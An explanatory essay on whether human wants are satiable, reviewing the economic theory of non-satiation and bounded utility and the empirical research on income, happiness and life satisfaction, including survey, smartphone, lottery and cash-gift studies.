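# Are human wants satiable? The empirical evidence

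## What would it mean for human wants to be satiable?

A want is satiable if some finite amount is enough to meet it. Economists have long asked whether human wants as a whole are satiable, and the answer affects how much further growth is worth to people who are already rich. Introductory economics courses teach that wants are unlimited, but according to a popular reading of happiness research, money stops mattering once a household has a comfortable income.

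Economics textbooks use the first answer to introduce scarcity, the starting point of their subject. Bain's *Is modern economics built on a lie?* quotes a textbook by the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, who write that scarcity exists "because people have unlimited wants in a world of limited resources". A teaching text from the University of Texas at Tyler calls the goods people want "virtually unlimited". But scarcity arises whenever people want more than is currently available, even if their wants are limited.

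The second answer goes back to a 2010 study by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton, who looked at surveys of 450,000 Americans from 2008 and 2009. McIntyre (2010) reported in *Money Can Buy Happiness* that they found happiness improved with income but levelled out at about $75,000 a year. Fortune (2025) still summarised the result as a plateau in happiness, alongside a later study that conflicted with it. The popular version leaves out that a different measure, which McIntyre calls a "sense of well-being", kept rising with income. Deaton said that people above $75,000 would feel they had a better life with more money even if their daily mood hardly changed.

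The two answers address different questions, though they look like opposites. The textbook claim is about what people would choose to have, while the happiness claim is about how people feel at different incomes. Someone may feel no better on $200,000 than on $100,000 and still take the better-paid job. Someone else may be sure that more money would improve their life but turn the job down because they value their evenings more. Three questions therefore need separate answers: whether satisfaction stops rising at some income, whether it keeps rising but only toward a ceiling, and whether people stop seeking more.

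### One good and resources in general

Food is the usual example of a want that people can satisfy. A hungry person values the first loaf of bread highly and the second somewhat less. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility. Each further unit adds less than the one before, though it may always add something. If there is a finite amount beyond which more bread adds nothing, that amount is a satiation point. *Doomed to Consume?* (Pettini and Musikanski, 2022) describes three stages. In shortage, each extra unit brings a large benefit. In the middle stage, the benefit shrinks without disappearing. In surfeit, consumers do not want the good at all. According to the paper, economists largely ignore this third stage.

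Ignoring this would be odd for bread, but it is easier to defend for money, because people who have enough bread can spend their money on something else. Pettini (2014), in *Beyond Non-Satiation*, finds this argument in the early marginalists, the nineteenth-century economists who built their theory on the value of one more unit. They held that needs form a hierarchy, and that a person can satisfy each need but a new one then takes its place. Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, use much the same definition in their empirical work, where wants are insatiable if new ones always emerge to replace those that people have satisfied.

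Evidence that people can get enough bread cannot refute the claim that wants never run out, because new wants may still arise. But that claim leaves open how much each new want matters. If each one matters much less than the last, the total benefit from meeting them all may be finite.

### What economists assume

In formal work, economists rely on a narrower assumption called local non-satiation. A bundle is a list of quantities, one for each good, such as bread, housing and concert tickets. Preferences are locally non-satiated if, for every bundle x and every distance ε greater than zero, there is another bundle within ε of x that the person strictly prefers to x. *Properties of Preferences*, a set of University of Wisconsin lecture notes on consumer theory, gives this definition. Equivalently, the person's utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred bundles, has no local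 maximum, whether a peak or a flat top.

This assumption is weaker than the textbook sentence. The preferred bundle may contain slightly less bread and slightly more housing, or it may contain no more of any good. A person can have had enough of almost every good and still satisfy the assumption, as long as some small change would be welcome. The improvement can be arbitrarily small, so the assumption doesn't imply that wants are large or urgent.

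A person whose preferences are locally non-satiated spends the whole budget, because any money left over would buy a slightly better bundle. A larger budget at the same prices likewise always allows something better. Local non-satiation therefore rules out a satiation point in income, but the gains from extra income can still shrink toward zero.

According to the University of Wisconsin notes, this is the weakest assumption that guarantees full spending, and without it no test could refute the theory, because whatever a person did, they might simply be indifferent among all the options. This justifies the assumption only as a convenience, and economists seem to know it. Bain reports that the editor of an economics journal rejected an article on the subject and wrote that very few economists seriously believe in "literal non-satiation". Bain concludes that textbook authors are lying to students.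 That criticism is stronger against the textbook sentence, which students are taught as a fact about human nature, than against the axiom, which causes little error in a model of people who are far from having enough.

Utility in this theory also records only which bundles a person would choose, not how they feel. The University of Wisconsin notes warn students against reading it as happiness or contentment. Critics sometimes miss this distinction. Pettini takes non-satiation to mean that, whatever people own, they will always be less happy than they would be with more. She also argues that it mirrors adaptation, the fading of a change in well-being as people get used to new circumstances, because in both cases what people have is never enough. The two ideas are similar in that respect, but non-satiation concerns choices and adaptation concerns feelings. A person who adapts completely and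 has non-satiated preferences will keep choosing more and never feel better for long.

### Satiation points and ceilings

If there is a satiation point, satisfaction rises with resources up to that point and then stays flat. If there is a ceiling but no satiation point, satisfaction keeps rising with resources but never exceeds a fixed level. If there is no ceiling, satisfaction may rise very slowly, but enough resources will raise it past any given level. Over a narrow range of resources, the three cases can look alike.

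The idea that the value of money differs from its amount is about three centuries old. Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, trace it to the 1720s, when Daniel Bernoulli and Cramer proposed that people judge gambles by a function of wealth instead of by wealth itself. A standard modern choice is the isoelastic utility function:

u(c) = (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1−η), with u(c) = ln c when η = 1.

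Here c is consumption as a multiple of some starting level, and η (eta) is the elasticity of marginal utility, the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when income rises by one per cent. The case η = 1 is written separately because the general formula would then divide zero by zero. As η approaches 1, the formula approaches the natural logarithm.

The slope of the function, u′(c) = c^(−η), is the value of a little more consumption. It is greater than zero for every finite c, whatever the value of η, so more consumption always adds some utility and there is no satiation point. If η is positive, the slope falls as c rises, which is diminishing marginal utility. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to half its previous value if η = 1 and to a quarter if η = 2.

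Whether there is a ceiling depends on how quickly the slope falls:

- **η above 1.** The function can be rewritten as u(c) = (1 − 1/c^(η−1))/(η−1). As c grows, the fraction 1/c^(η−1) shrinks toward zero, so utility climbs toward 1/(η−1) without ever arriving. This is bounded utility.
- **η equal to 1.** To reach a utility of N, consumption must equal e^N (e is about 2.718). That may be an enormous amount, but it is finite for every N, so there is no ceiling.
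- **η below 1.** The exponent 1−η is positive, so c^(1−η) grows past any number, and utility grows with it.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) has the same threshold, though it writes γ for η and adds a constant to the function. Infinite consumption yields infinite utility if γ is 1 or below, but only finite utility if γ is above 1.

The following table applies the formula to four values of η. Every column starts at zero with the same slope.

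| Consumption (multiple of start) | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 1.1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 4.32 | 2.30 | 2.06 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 18.0 | 4.61 | 3.69 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 61.2 | 6.91 | 4.99 | 0.999 |
| Ceiling | none | none | 10 | 1 |

A person with η = 2 is nine tenths of the way to the ceiling once consumption has risen tenfold. A person with η = 1.1 also has a ceiling, but needs about a thousandfold increase to get halfway there and a ten-billionfold increase to get nine tenths of the way. A ceiling is therefore poor evidence that "enough" is near. The formula also simplifies by holding η constant at every level of consumption, and estimates of η come from the incomes people actually have.

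Whether there is a ceiling matters for choices that involve risk, but not for choices among amounts that are certain, since more is better than less in every column. Suppose someone whose consumption is 2 can toss a coin that lowers it to 1 on heads and raises it to a prize X on tails. If η = 1, the toss is worth taking if X exceeds 4. If η = 2, keeping 2 is worth 0.5, while the toss is worth half of (1 − 1/X), which is less than 0.5 for every finite X, so no prize is large enough to make the toss worth taking.

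### Needs that depend on other people

So far the formula covers a person who cares only about their own consumption. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) considered what would happen if people became, on average, eight times better off within a century. He divided needs into absolute needs, which people feel whatever the situation of others, and relative needs, which they feel only if satisfying them makes them feel superior to others. He thought relative needs may be insatiable, because they rise with the general standard of living, but absolute needs might be satisfied sooner than people expect.

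Keynes considered absolute needs "satisfied" when people prefer to devote their further energies to non-economic purposes. This is a test of behaviour, so a person could pass it even if more income would still benefit them a little, as long as friendship or music had come to matter more. His forecast of much shorter working hours therefore required only that the gains from income fall below the gains from other uses of time, not that wants have a satiation point.

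Keynes also saw that people can keep wanting more after they stop enjoying it. He distinguished the love of money as a possession from the love of money as a means to "the enjoyments and realities of life", and expected some people to keep pursuing wealth blindly after their needs were met. But he wrote that it would remain reasonable to pursue economic ends for others after it had ceased to be reasonable for oneself. Someone who wants nothing more for themselves may still want a great deal for the poor or for their children. Some goods are also hard to place in just one of his two classes of needs. A house near a good school meets an absolute need for shelter, but its price depends partly on how many other families want the same street, as with what economists now call positional goods.

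### How surveys measure satisfaction

To find out whether satisfaction levels off, researchers have to ask people about it, which they do in two main ways. Life evaluation is a person's judgement of their life as a whole, which surveys usually record on a scale from 0 to 10. Emotional well-being is how good or bad a person feels from moment to moment or over a day, and researchers measure it by asking about particular feelings. *What Promotes the Happiness of Vacationers?* describes it as the frequency and intensity of experiences such as joy, anxiety, sadness, anger and affection. *The Money Buffer Effect in China* points out that positive and negative feelings need separate questions because one is not simply the opposite of the other. More money might reduce worry, for example, without adding joy.

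The questions also differ in the time they cover. According to *Income Trajectories and Subjective Well-Being*, surveys ask about emotions over a specific period but usually set no time frame for life satisfaction. Recent changes in income may therefore affect reported emotions more, and long-term trends may affect life satisfaction more, though the paper treats this as an open question. The two measures can differ without contradicting each other. For example, a surgeon may rate her life at 9 even though she spent most of yesterday tired and tense.

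Neither measure records whether people want more, and someone who answers 10 may still want a larger house. A person who already answers 10 also cannot report an improvement, so average scores must eventually flatten even if well-being keeps rising. *Subjective Well-Being and Income* (Stevenson and Wolfers, 2013) found that reported well-being rises roughly with the logarithm of income, with no sign of a satiation point in its data. If each point on the scale counts as an equal step in utility, that is the curve for η = 1, which has no upper limit, although the scale stops at 10.

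## Does happiness stop rising above a certain income?

The claim that happiness stops rising at a comfortable income rests mainly on *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010). The paper used a survey in which the polling company Gallup interviewed 1,000 Americans a day. Interviewers asked yes-or-no questions about feelings, such as whether people had felt happiness, worry or stress during a lot of the previous day. Kahneman and Deaton averaged the answers on happiness, enjoyment and frequent smiling into a score for positive feelings, and the answers on worry and sadness into a score for low mood. People also evaluated their lives by placing them on a ladder numbered from 0 to 10.

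Gallup recorded income in bands, so the study could only compare one band with the next. The table shows how average answers differed between the three highest bands, in percentage points for feelings and in steps for the ladder.

| | From $60,000–90,000 to $90,000–120,000 | From $90,000–120,000 to over $120,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings | +0.82 | +0.35 |
| Worry and sadness | −1.31 | +0.13 |
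| Stress | +0.16 | +0.55 |
| Ladder | +0.23 | +0.23 |

Mood improved between the first two bands, except for stress, which had already levelled off at about $60,000. None of the differences in feelings between the top two bands was statistically significant, though the difference in positive feelings came close. Those two bands included more than 110,000 people. Kahneman and Deaton concluded that emotional well-being levels off between $60,000 and $90,000. The famous $75,000 figure is the midpoint of that range.

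Scores on the life-evaluation ladder rose by the same amount at both income steps, so life evaluation showed no satiation point in the range the study covered. The data can't show whether it levels off within the top band, which grouped households earning $130,000 with those earning $1 million.

Kahneman and Deaton suggested that beyond $75,000 a year, more money may no longer help people do what matters most to their mood, such as seeing friends, avoiding pain and enjoying leisure. They also thought high incomes probably bring some harms that offset the pleasures people can buy. Their evidence on hardship was clearer. Having a headache went with a larger percentage-point rise in worry or sadness among the poor. Among people with less than $1,000 a month, 38 per cent of those without headaches reported worry or sadness, compared with 70 per cent of those with headaches. Among people with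 at least $3,000 a month, the figures were 19 and 38 per cent.

### A worldwide search for satiation points

Jebb, Tay and colleagues (2018), in *Happiness, income satiation and turning points around the world*, looked for plateaus in Gallup's worldwide poll of 1.7 million people. They found that positive feelings stopped rising with income at $60,000 and negative feelings stopped falling at $75,000, close to the American result. Life evaluation also levelled off, at $95,000, whereas Kahneman and Deaton had found no plateau for it.

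Before estimating these amounts, Jebb and colleagues converted local incomes into dollars of equal purchasing power and divided each household's income by the square root of the number of people in it, because people who live together share costs. The satiation point for life evaluation is therefore $95,000 for a person living alone and $190,000 for a household of four.

To find the plateaus, Jebb and colleagues fitted splines to the data. A spline is a curve made of several pieces joined at points called knots, which lets its shape vary from one piece to the next. They usually began with six knots, inspected the plotted curve, and used fewer if it seemed to follow random noise. They looked for the income at which the curve stopped rising, and compared well-being at that point with the average among people above it.

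This procedure leaves room for judgement, which can greatly change the estimate. For negative feelings in Western Europe, a curve with six knots gave a satiation point of $95,000. Jebb and colleagues thought that this curve fitted noise and replaced it with a four-knot curve, which lowered the estimate to $50,000. Their estimates for life evaluation also varied by region, from $35,000 in Latin America to $125,000 in Australia and New Zealand.

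The larger problem is that few people in the poll were rich. Only 12,800 people, about 1 per cent of those in the analysis of life evaluation, had incomes above the global satiation point of $95,000. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 686 people were above even the much lower regional point of $40,000. People above the global point rated their lives at 7.40 on average, slightly below the 7.58 that the curve gave at that point, which is why the paper's title includes "turning points". A small number of errors in the income data could produce such a dip. If two in every thousand people with ordinary incomes were wrongly recorded as earning more than $95,000, they would make up nearly a fifth of the group recorded above it.

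To check for this risk, Jebb and colleagues compared the incomes in the poll with official statistics for the United States, Australia and Hong Kong, and found broadly similar distributions. Their global estimate was still $95,000 when they used only incomes that people had stated exactly. These checks make large errors unlikely, but an overall distribution can look right even if some people gave the wrong income.

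*Subjective Well-Being and Income* looked for a satiation point at much lower incomes and found none. Researchers had often claimed that well-being stops rising once national income per head passes some level between $8,000 and $25,000, but Stevenson and Wolfers noted that nobody had formally tested this with statistics. They related well-being to the logarithm of income and let the line bend at a chosen threshold. If basic needs were all that mattered, the line should be flat above the threshold, or at least less steep. With the threshold at $15,000, the line for the ladder question across 155 countries was steeper above the threshold, with a slope of 0.67 compared with 0.25 below it.

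Stevenson and Wolfers also report no support for satiation when they compare rich and poor people in the same country. Their result is strong evidence against a plateau at the point where people can meet basic needs. It conflicts with Jebb and colleagues' finding less than it seems to, because happiness could still be rising at $25,000 and level off at $95,000.

Most of the other evidence on life evaluation goes against a plateau. *Income raises human well-being indefinitely, but age consistently slashes it* found that the contribution of income shrinks as people get richer but stays positive throughout. Even the same percentage rise in income mattered less to the rich than to people near the poverty line, so the benefit faded faster than a logarithm implies. "Indefinitely" is too strong, though, because no survey can observe incomes higher than those of its respondents.

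### Asking people how they feel now

The 2010 questions about mood relied on people's memory of the previous day and allowed only yes-or-no answers. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, avoided both weaknesses. A smartphone app signalled participants at random moments in their waking hours, three times a day unless they chose otherwise, and asked "How do you feel right now?" They answered by marking a point on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". The study gathered about 1.7 million answers from 33,391 employed American adults. Some participants also rated their satisfaction with life on a similar scale.

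Killingsworth found no plateau. Average mood rose in a straight line with the logarithm of household income, with almost the same slope up to $80,000 (0.109) as above it (0.110). Life satisfaction rose in the same way. A straight line on this scale means that equal percentage differences in income go with equal differences in mood, so the expected mood gap between households on $20,000 and $60,000 is the same as between households on $60,000 and $180,000.

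The pattern varied somewhat by feeling. Above $80,000, people with higher incomes felt more confident, proud and interested, and less sad and bored, but they did not report significantly less fear, anger or stress. The 2010 survey also found no improvement in stress at higher incomes. People with higher incomes were also more likely to say they had too little time.

Killingsworth looked for explanations in the participants' other answers. A sense of control over one's life accounted statistically for 74 per cent of the link between income and mood, and trouble paying bills accounted for 38 per cent. The two figures overlap, so they can't be added together. The link also depended on how much people cared about money, so a single curve for the whole population describes some people badly. Mood rose with income more than four times as steeply among people who considered money important as among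 those who considered it unimportant. Low earners were happier if they thought money unimportant, while high earners were happier if they thought it important.

The study's weakness is its sample. Participants chose to join a project about tracking happiness, their median age was 33, and only 36 per cent were men. Killingsworth argues that an unrepresentative sample is unlikely to produce such a straight line by chance. He also points out that the link between income and life satisfaction matched the one found in representative surveys. That is reassuring about the general trend but less so about the top of the income range, because only 1.2 per cent of participants, roughly 400 people, had household incomes above $500,000, and Killingsworth treated all of them as earning $625,000.

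Some studies of daily mood find no link between income and happiness. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* describes two, an analysis of the American Time Use Survey and a German study that repeated the result. Killingsworth mentions similar studies, in which people with higher incomes reported less sadness but no more happiness. All of these studies relied on remembered feelings.

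### Two patterns in the same data

Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked on the disagreement together, without Deaton, in an adversarial collaboration. In this method, researchers with opposing results run a joint study with a neutral colleague, here the psychologist Barbara Mellers. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) accepted that average mood in the phone data rises steadily with the logarithm of income. They also accepted that the flattening reported in 2010 was real, and looked for where it appeared in the newer data.

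Killingsworth and colleagues first point to a ceiling effect in the 2010 study's yes-or-no questions. Anyone who answered yes to happiness, enjoyment and smiling got the highest possible score for positive feelings, and average scores in the high-income bands were already at 89 per cent of the maximum. The researchers compare these questions to a cognitive test that nearly all healthy people pass, which can measure the severity of dementia but not differences in ability among healthy people. Similarly, the 2010 questions could separate unhappy people from the rest but could not show whether the rest became happier. On Killingsworth's continuous scale, only 5.5 per cent of answers were at the top.

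The European study *Economic development and emotional well-being* compared 33 countries, using several questions about feelings with graded answers, and found a clear link between national income and emotional well-being. This supports the explanation by suggesting that earlier studies may have found weak links partly because their measures were cruder.

If the 2010 questions mainly measured unhappiness, the flattening should appear among unhappy people in the phone data. To test this, Killingsworth and colleagues used quantile regression, which can describe how happiness changes with income at different points in the distribution, whereas ordinary regression describes only the change in the average. For example, it can show how happiness at the 15th percentile, the level that 15 per cent of people in an income band fall below, differs between bands.

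Killingsworth and colleagues estimated separate slopes for incomes below and above $100,000, roughly the upper end of the 2010 plateau band adjusted for inflation. The table gives some of their slopes for the less happy part of the distribution. A slope of 1.9 means that a doubling of income goes with about 1.3 more points on a 100-point happiness scale.

| Position in the happiness distribution | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
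|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile (least happy) | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 15th percentile | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 20th percentile | 1.84 | 0.62 |
| 25th percentile | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 35th percentile | 1.26 | 1.21 |

Up to the 15th percentile of happiness, the slopes above $100,000 were indistinguishable from zero. The slope was borderline at the 20th percentile, and from the 25th upward happiness clearly kept rising with income. At the 85th percentile, the slope was steeper above $100,000 than below it. The flattening among the least happy people and the steepening among the happiest roughly offset each other in the average, which is why Killingsworth had found a straight line in 2021.

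Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that the unhappiness that remains above $100,000 may come from causes that money does not relieve, such as heartbreak, bereavement and clinical depression. That is plausible, but their data do not test it. The least happy people on $50,000 and the least happy on $200,000 are also different people, so the table does not show what would happen to an unhappy person who got a raise. The joint paper, like the 2010 and 2021 studies it was meant to reconcile, compares people with different incomes at one time, so it cannot establish that money causes the difference in happiness.

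### How large are the differences?

Even without a plateau, the link between income and mood is weak. The correlation in the phone data is 0.09, so income accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in mood between people. For life satisfaction the correlation is 0.17, so income accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation. Median happiness differs by about five points out of 100 between households on $15,000 and those on $250,000.

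The step from $15,000 to $250,000 is about four doublings, so each doubling goes with roughly 1.2 points. This makes it possible to work out what the straight line implies at different incomes:

- **From $50,000 to $100,000.** Income doubles, and expected happiness rises by about 1.2 points. The household has $50,000 more.
- **From $500,000 to $1 million.** Income doubles again, and expected happiness again rises by about 1.2 points. This time the household needs $500,000 more.

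If the household on $500,000 received only $50,000 more, its income would rise by 10% and its expected happiness by less than 0.2 points. A constant slope on a logarithmic scale therefore implies diminishing marginal utility. A gain of ten points would take about eight doublings of income, to more than 250 times the starting level. The second of the two steps is also an extrapolation, because incomes above $500,000 can't be told apart in the phone data.

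In the 2010 survey, people in the higher-income part of the sample had about four times the income of the others and rated their lives 0.64 steps higher on the ladder, after adjustment for age, marriage, health and other circumstances. The same income difference went with 3 percentage points more positive feelings and 6 points less worry and sadness. Having a headache went with a difference in mood more than three times as large as the one that went with income. The comparison is a little unfair, because a headache directly affects answers about that day, while income affects a person's whole life. Kahneman and Deaton rejected the view that the effects of income are too small to matter.

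*Daniel Kahneman's Underappreciated Last Published Paper* (Capra and Kniesner, 2025) argues that the joint reanalysis gives no support for diminishing marginal utility, and that this weakens the case for giving extra weight to gains for the poor in cost-benefit analysis. Capra and Kniesner seem to confuse a constant gain per doubling of income with a constant gain per dollar. For an extra dollar to matter as much at $500,000 as at $50,000, the slope of happiness against log income would have to be ten times as steep at the higher income. Killingsworth and colleagues found a steeper slope among the happiest people, but they describe both this and the flattening as small variations in a small effect. Killingsworth had also written in 2021 that an extra dollar matters less the more a person earns.

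### Is there a threshold at $100,000, or anywhere?

Killingsworth and colleagues divided the sample at $100,000, a threshold they took from the 2010 study and adjusted for inflation rather than estimated from the phone data. Two researchers have since reanalysed the data without fixing the threshold at $100,000 and reached opposite conclusions.

Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, doubts that the flattening exists. He points out that the joint analysis fitted two separate lines, which did not have to meet at $100,000. Among the least happy 15 per cent, happiness jumps upward at that point, which the explanation about heartbreak and depression does not predict. When Arslan required the lines to meet, the change in slope was not significant at any of the percentiles that the joint paper discusses. Flexible curves did not fit clearly better than straight lines,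 and with them happiness among the least happy seemed to keep rising until at least $200,000, above which there were too few people to tell.

Arslan also offers other explanations in case the flattening is real. Income might have less predictable effects among the rich, so that most use it well while a few make themselves miserable. Happiness might also depend on the money people have left to spend after taxes, debts and living costs, whereas the survey recorded gross income.

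Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, concluded instead that flattening is more widespread than was reported in the joint paper. He kept two separate lines but chose the income threshold that gave the best fit, which fell between $175,000 and $250,000. With the threshold at $200,000, happiness was flat above it at every percentile he examined, including among the happiest people.

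This would be a striking result if it held up, but it depends on very little information. Only about 3,000 participants, or 9 per cent, had incomes above $200,000, and the study placed them in just three groups, with assigned incomes of $250,000, $400,000 and $625,000. No assigned income lies between $175,000 and $250,000, so every threshold in that range divides the sample in the same way. If the overall trend continued, the highest group would be only about 1.6 points happier than the group on $250,000, which is hard to detect among so few people. Bennedsen's lines also do not have to meet at the threshold, so a flat line above $200,000 can follow a jump there.

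The phone data are therefore good evidence that average mood keeps rising past $75,000, up to about $200,000. They are weak evidence about higher incomes, and they do not settle whether the least happy people stop benefiting from extra income at $100,000. A survey that included several thousand people with incomes above $500,000 and recorded income in narrower bands could do much more to resolve both questions than reanalyzing the same answers.

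### The very rich

Studies of wealthy people cover the top of the range, though they usually measure wealth instead of income. *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predicts Their Happiness* (Donnelly et al., 2018) surveyed more than 4,000 millionaires in two samples. Wealthier millionaires were modestly happier than less wealthy ones, but only above about $8 million in one sample and $10 million in the other. People who had earned their wealth were moderately happier than people who had inherited the same amount. How people became rich may therefore explain some of the difference in happiness between the rich and everyone else.

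*Money and Happiness* (Killingsworth, 2024) compared 33,269 employed American adults from Killingsworth's phone project with two wealthy groups from earlier research: 49 people from Forbes magazine's list of the richest Americans, who had answered a questionnaire in the 1980s, and 2,129 millionaires studied by Donnelly and colleagues. Both wealthy groups reported more satisfaction with life than people earning over $500,000 a year. The gap in satisfaction between the wealthy and people on middle incomes was nearly three times the gap between people on middle and low incomes. Killingsworth released the paper on his own website, without peer review.

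The larger gap at the top could arise even if each doubling of money added the same amount of happiness, because multimillionaires may be many doublings above the middle, while the middle is only one or two above the poor. The gap therefore does not mean that money matters more to the rich.

The group of 49 is too small for a precise estimate. If answers on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2, the average of 49 people has a margin of error of about a third of a point. The group of 2,129 is large enough, but people in both groups chose whether to answer, and contented people may have been more willing to do so. A larger sample would not remove any such bias. The groups also come from different surveys in different decades, and researchers had no record of how satisfied the members were before they became rich.

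These comparisons still count against a low satiation point for life satisfaction. If satisfaction stopped rising at $95,000, both wealthy groups should be about as satisfied as other people above that level, unless selection explains the difference. The comparisons are less useful for deciding whether the curve is exactly logarithmic or slowly approaching a ceiling. They also concern life satisfaction, which showed no plateau in the 2010 study either, so they leave open whether billionaires feel any better day to day than other high earners, such as surgeons.

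## Does money itself make people more satisfied, and does the effect last?

Surveys that compare people on different incomes cannot show how much of the gap in their happiness comes from money. Happiness may raise income, since cheerful people may do better at work and depression can lead to job loss. Something else may also raise both. *Experimental evidence on the relationship between income and health*, a funding proposal for an American trial, lists similar possibilities for health. Income may pay for medical care, illness may make it hard to work, or a third factor such as education may influence both. Researchers can measure education and adjust for it, but they rarely have a good measure of temperament from before people started earning.

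A random draw can isolate the effect of money. Suppose a draw decides which of 1,000 applicants receive $10,000. Before the draw, winners and losers have, on average, the same health, education and temperament, including traits that nobody measured. Happiness cannot influence who wins. If the winners are happier than the losers a year later, by more than chance would produce, the money caused the difference. Ordinary lotteries are close to this, but people who buy more tickets win more often, so researchers have to compare players who had the same chance of winning.

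### The study of 22 winners

The belief that lottery winners end up no happier goes back to *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978). The study compared 22 winners of the Illinois State Lottery with 22 controls from the same areas and 29 people paralysed in accidents. Winners did not differ significantly from the controls in past, present or expected happiness. The New Republic's *Winning the Lottery or A Car Accident* cites the study for the popular reading that a lottery can't buy happiness.

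Groups of 22 are too small to support that answer. The difference between two such groups has a margin of error of about 0.6 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how far people's answers typically fall from the average). The study had a four-in-five chance of detecting a gain only if the true gain was more than 0.8 standard deviations, or about 1.6 points on a typical ten-point scale of life satisfaction.

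Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, recalculated Brickman and his colleagues' 1978 result per $100,000 won. At the winners' average prize of $1.18 million in 2011 dollars, the recalculated figures imply that winners were about 0.17 standard deviations happier than the controls. The margin of error extends from 0.4 lower to 0.7 higher, so the data are compatible with either no gain or a large one. The 1978 study also recruited its controls through the phone book, not from among lottery players, so the two groups may have differed before anyone won.

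### Lottery players in Sweden

Lindqvist and colleagues had a much larger sample. In 2016, Sweden's statistical agency surveyed people who had taken part in lottery draws 5 to 22 years earlier, between 1994 and 2011, and 3,362 of them (69 per cent) responded. The respondents had won $277 million in total after tax. Most prizes were below $50,000, but most of the study's information comes from the 415 prizes above $200,000, the largest of which was about $1.6 million.

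The players came from two kinds of lottery. In a subscription lottery, the researchers compared each winner of at least a million kronor (about $145,000) with four non-winners of the same sex and age who held the same number of tickets. In a scratch-card lottery, lucky players go on a television show where another draw decides how much they win, so the researchers compared people who had drawn different amounts from the same set of prizes. The invitation to take part did not mention lotteries, so winners were less likely to answer with their luck in mind. The researchers published their analysis plan before seeing any answers.

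The table shows the effect of each $100,000 won, in standard deviations. The range is the 95 per cent confidence interval.

| Measure | Effect of $100,000 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with personal finances | 0.067 | 0.043 to 0.091 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.037 | 0.010 to 0.064 |
| Happiness | 0.016 | −0.011 to 0.043 |
| Mental health | 0.013 | −0.018 to 0.044 |

Winning made people more satisfied with their lives. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero, though the estimates don't rule out modest gains. The mental health questions asked how often people had experienced particular feelings in the previous two weeks, so they come closest to measuring emotional well-being. The happiness question asked how happy people were, "all things considered", which mixes feeling with judgement. Kahneman and Deaton reported the same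 division between life evaluation and feelings in 2010, but in this study a random draw decided who got the money.

An extra $100,000 raised life satisfaction by only about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Lindqvist and colleagues estimate that shortening a person's daily commute by 25 to 40 minutes would have about the same effect.

A lump sum is hard to compare with an annual income, so the researchers converted each prize into the yearly income it would provide over 20 years, which is about $6,000 for a $100,000 prize. The effect on life satisfaction was about as large as the gap in surveys between people whose incomes differ by that amount. The effect on happiness and mental health was only about a third of the corresponding gap. The conversion is rough, but it suggests that ordinary surveys are about right on how money affects life satisfaction and overstate its effect on feelings.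 If the same proportion applied to Killingsworth's phone data, a doubling of income would raise mood by about 0.4 points out of 100 instead of 1.2.

Winners generally did not squander their prizes. They were still measurably wealthier well over a decade later, and they cut their working hours only modestly. Their greater satisfaction with their finances statistically accounted for 73 per cent of the gain in life satisfaction.

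A prize makes its winner richer than before and also richer than the neighbours, so the study cannot show what would happen if everyone became richer. It also provides little evidence on whether there is an income above which more money stops raising satisfaction, because few prizes were very large compared with what winners would earn over the rest of their lives, and the typical household had only about $47,000 a year to spend before the draw.

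Other lottery studies have reported much larger benefits, but small samples can exaggerate an effect as well as miss it. A British study from 2007 used 137 wins averaging $8,800, and its estimate for mental health is equivalent to nearly three standard deviations per $100,000. Lindqvist and colleagues calculated that an earlier Swedish study had only a 6.5 per cent chance of detecting the largest effect on mental health that their own results allow. A study with so little power can reach statistical significance only if chance inflates its estimate, and a significant result from the Swedish study would overstate that effect almost sevenfold on average.

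### Cash gifts

Researchers can also give money away at random. In *Wealth redistribution promotes happiness* (Dwyer and Dunn, 2022), two anonymous donors gave $10,000 to each of 200 people in seven countries, while a control group of 100 received nothing. The conference organisation TED recruited participants from English-speaking Twitter users in Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Australia, Canada, the United States and Britain (Pinker, *How Happy Can a Windfall Make You?*). Recipients had to spend the money within three months. Their purchases ranged from smartphones to housing (UBC News, *Money buys happiness in different ways depending on where you live*, 2025).

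People who received a cash gift became happier than the control group, and the difference remained after six months, when they had already spent the money. The gains were three times as large in the lower-income countries as in the higher-income ones. Bendix reported in *Small study suggests money can buy happiness* that the gift made no detectable difference among people with household incomes above $123,000.

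A small study would produce a figure like that even if the benefit never reached zero, so the figure does not establish a satiation point. A gift of $10,000 equals half a year's income for a household on $20,000, but only 8 per cent for a household on $123,000. If equal percentage gains in income bring equal gains in happiness, the richer household should benefit about a fifth as much. An effect that small is hard to detect with 200 recipients, only some of whom were rich. A fair test would have given the richer households about $60,000 each.

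Kaiser and Oswald (2022) raise a different difficulty in *Inequality, well-being, and the problem of the unknown reporting function*, a commentary on the experiment. The effect of the gift fell steadily with the logarithm of the recipient's income, which seems to show diminishing marginal utility. But researchers observe only the number that people choose on a scale. If people hesitate to give a 9 or a 10, someone who moves up from an 8 will report a smaller gain than someone who moves up from a 4, even if both feel the same improvement. Kaiser and Oswald think the experiment's conclusion is probably right, but say that nobody yet knows how reported happiness relates to actual happiness. Random assignment can establish that money makes people happier, but not how quickly the benefit shrinks as income rises.

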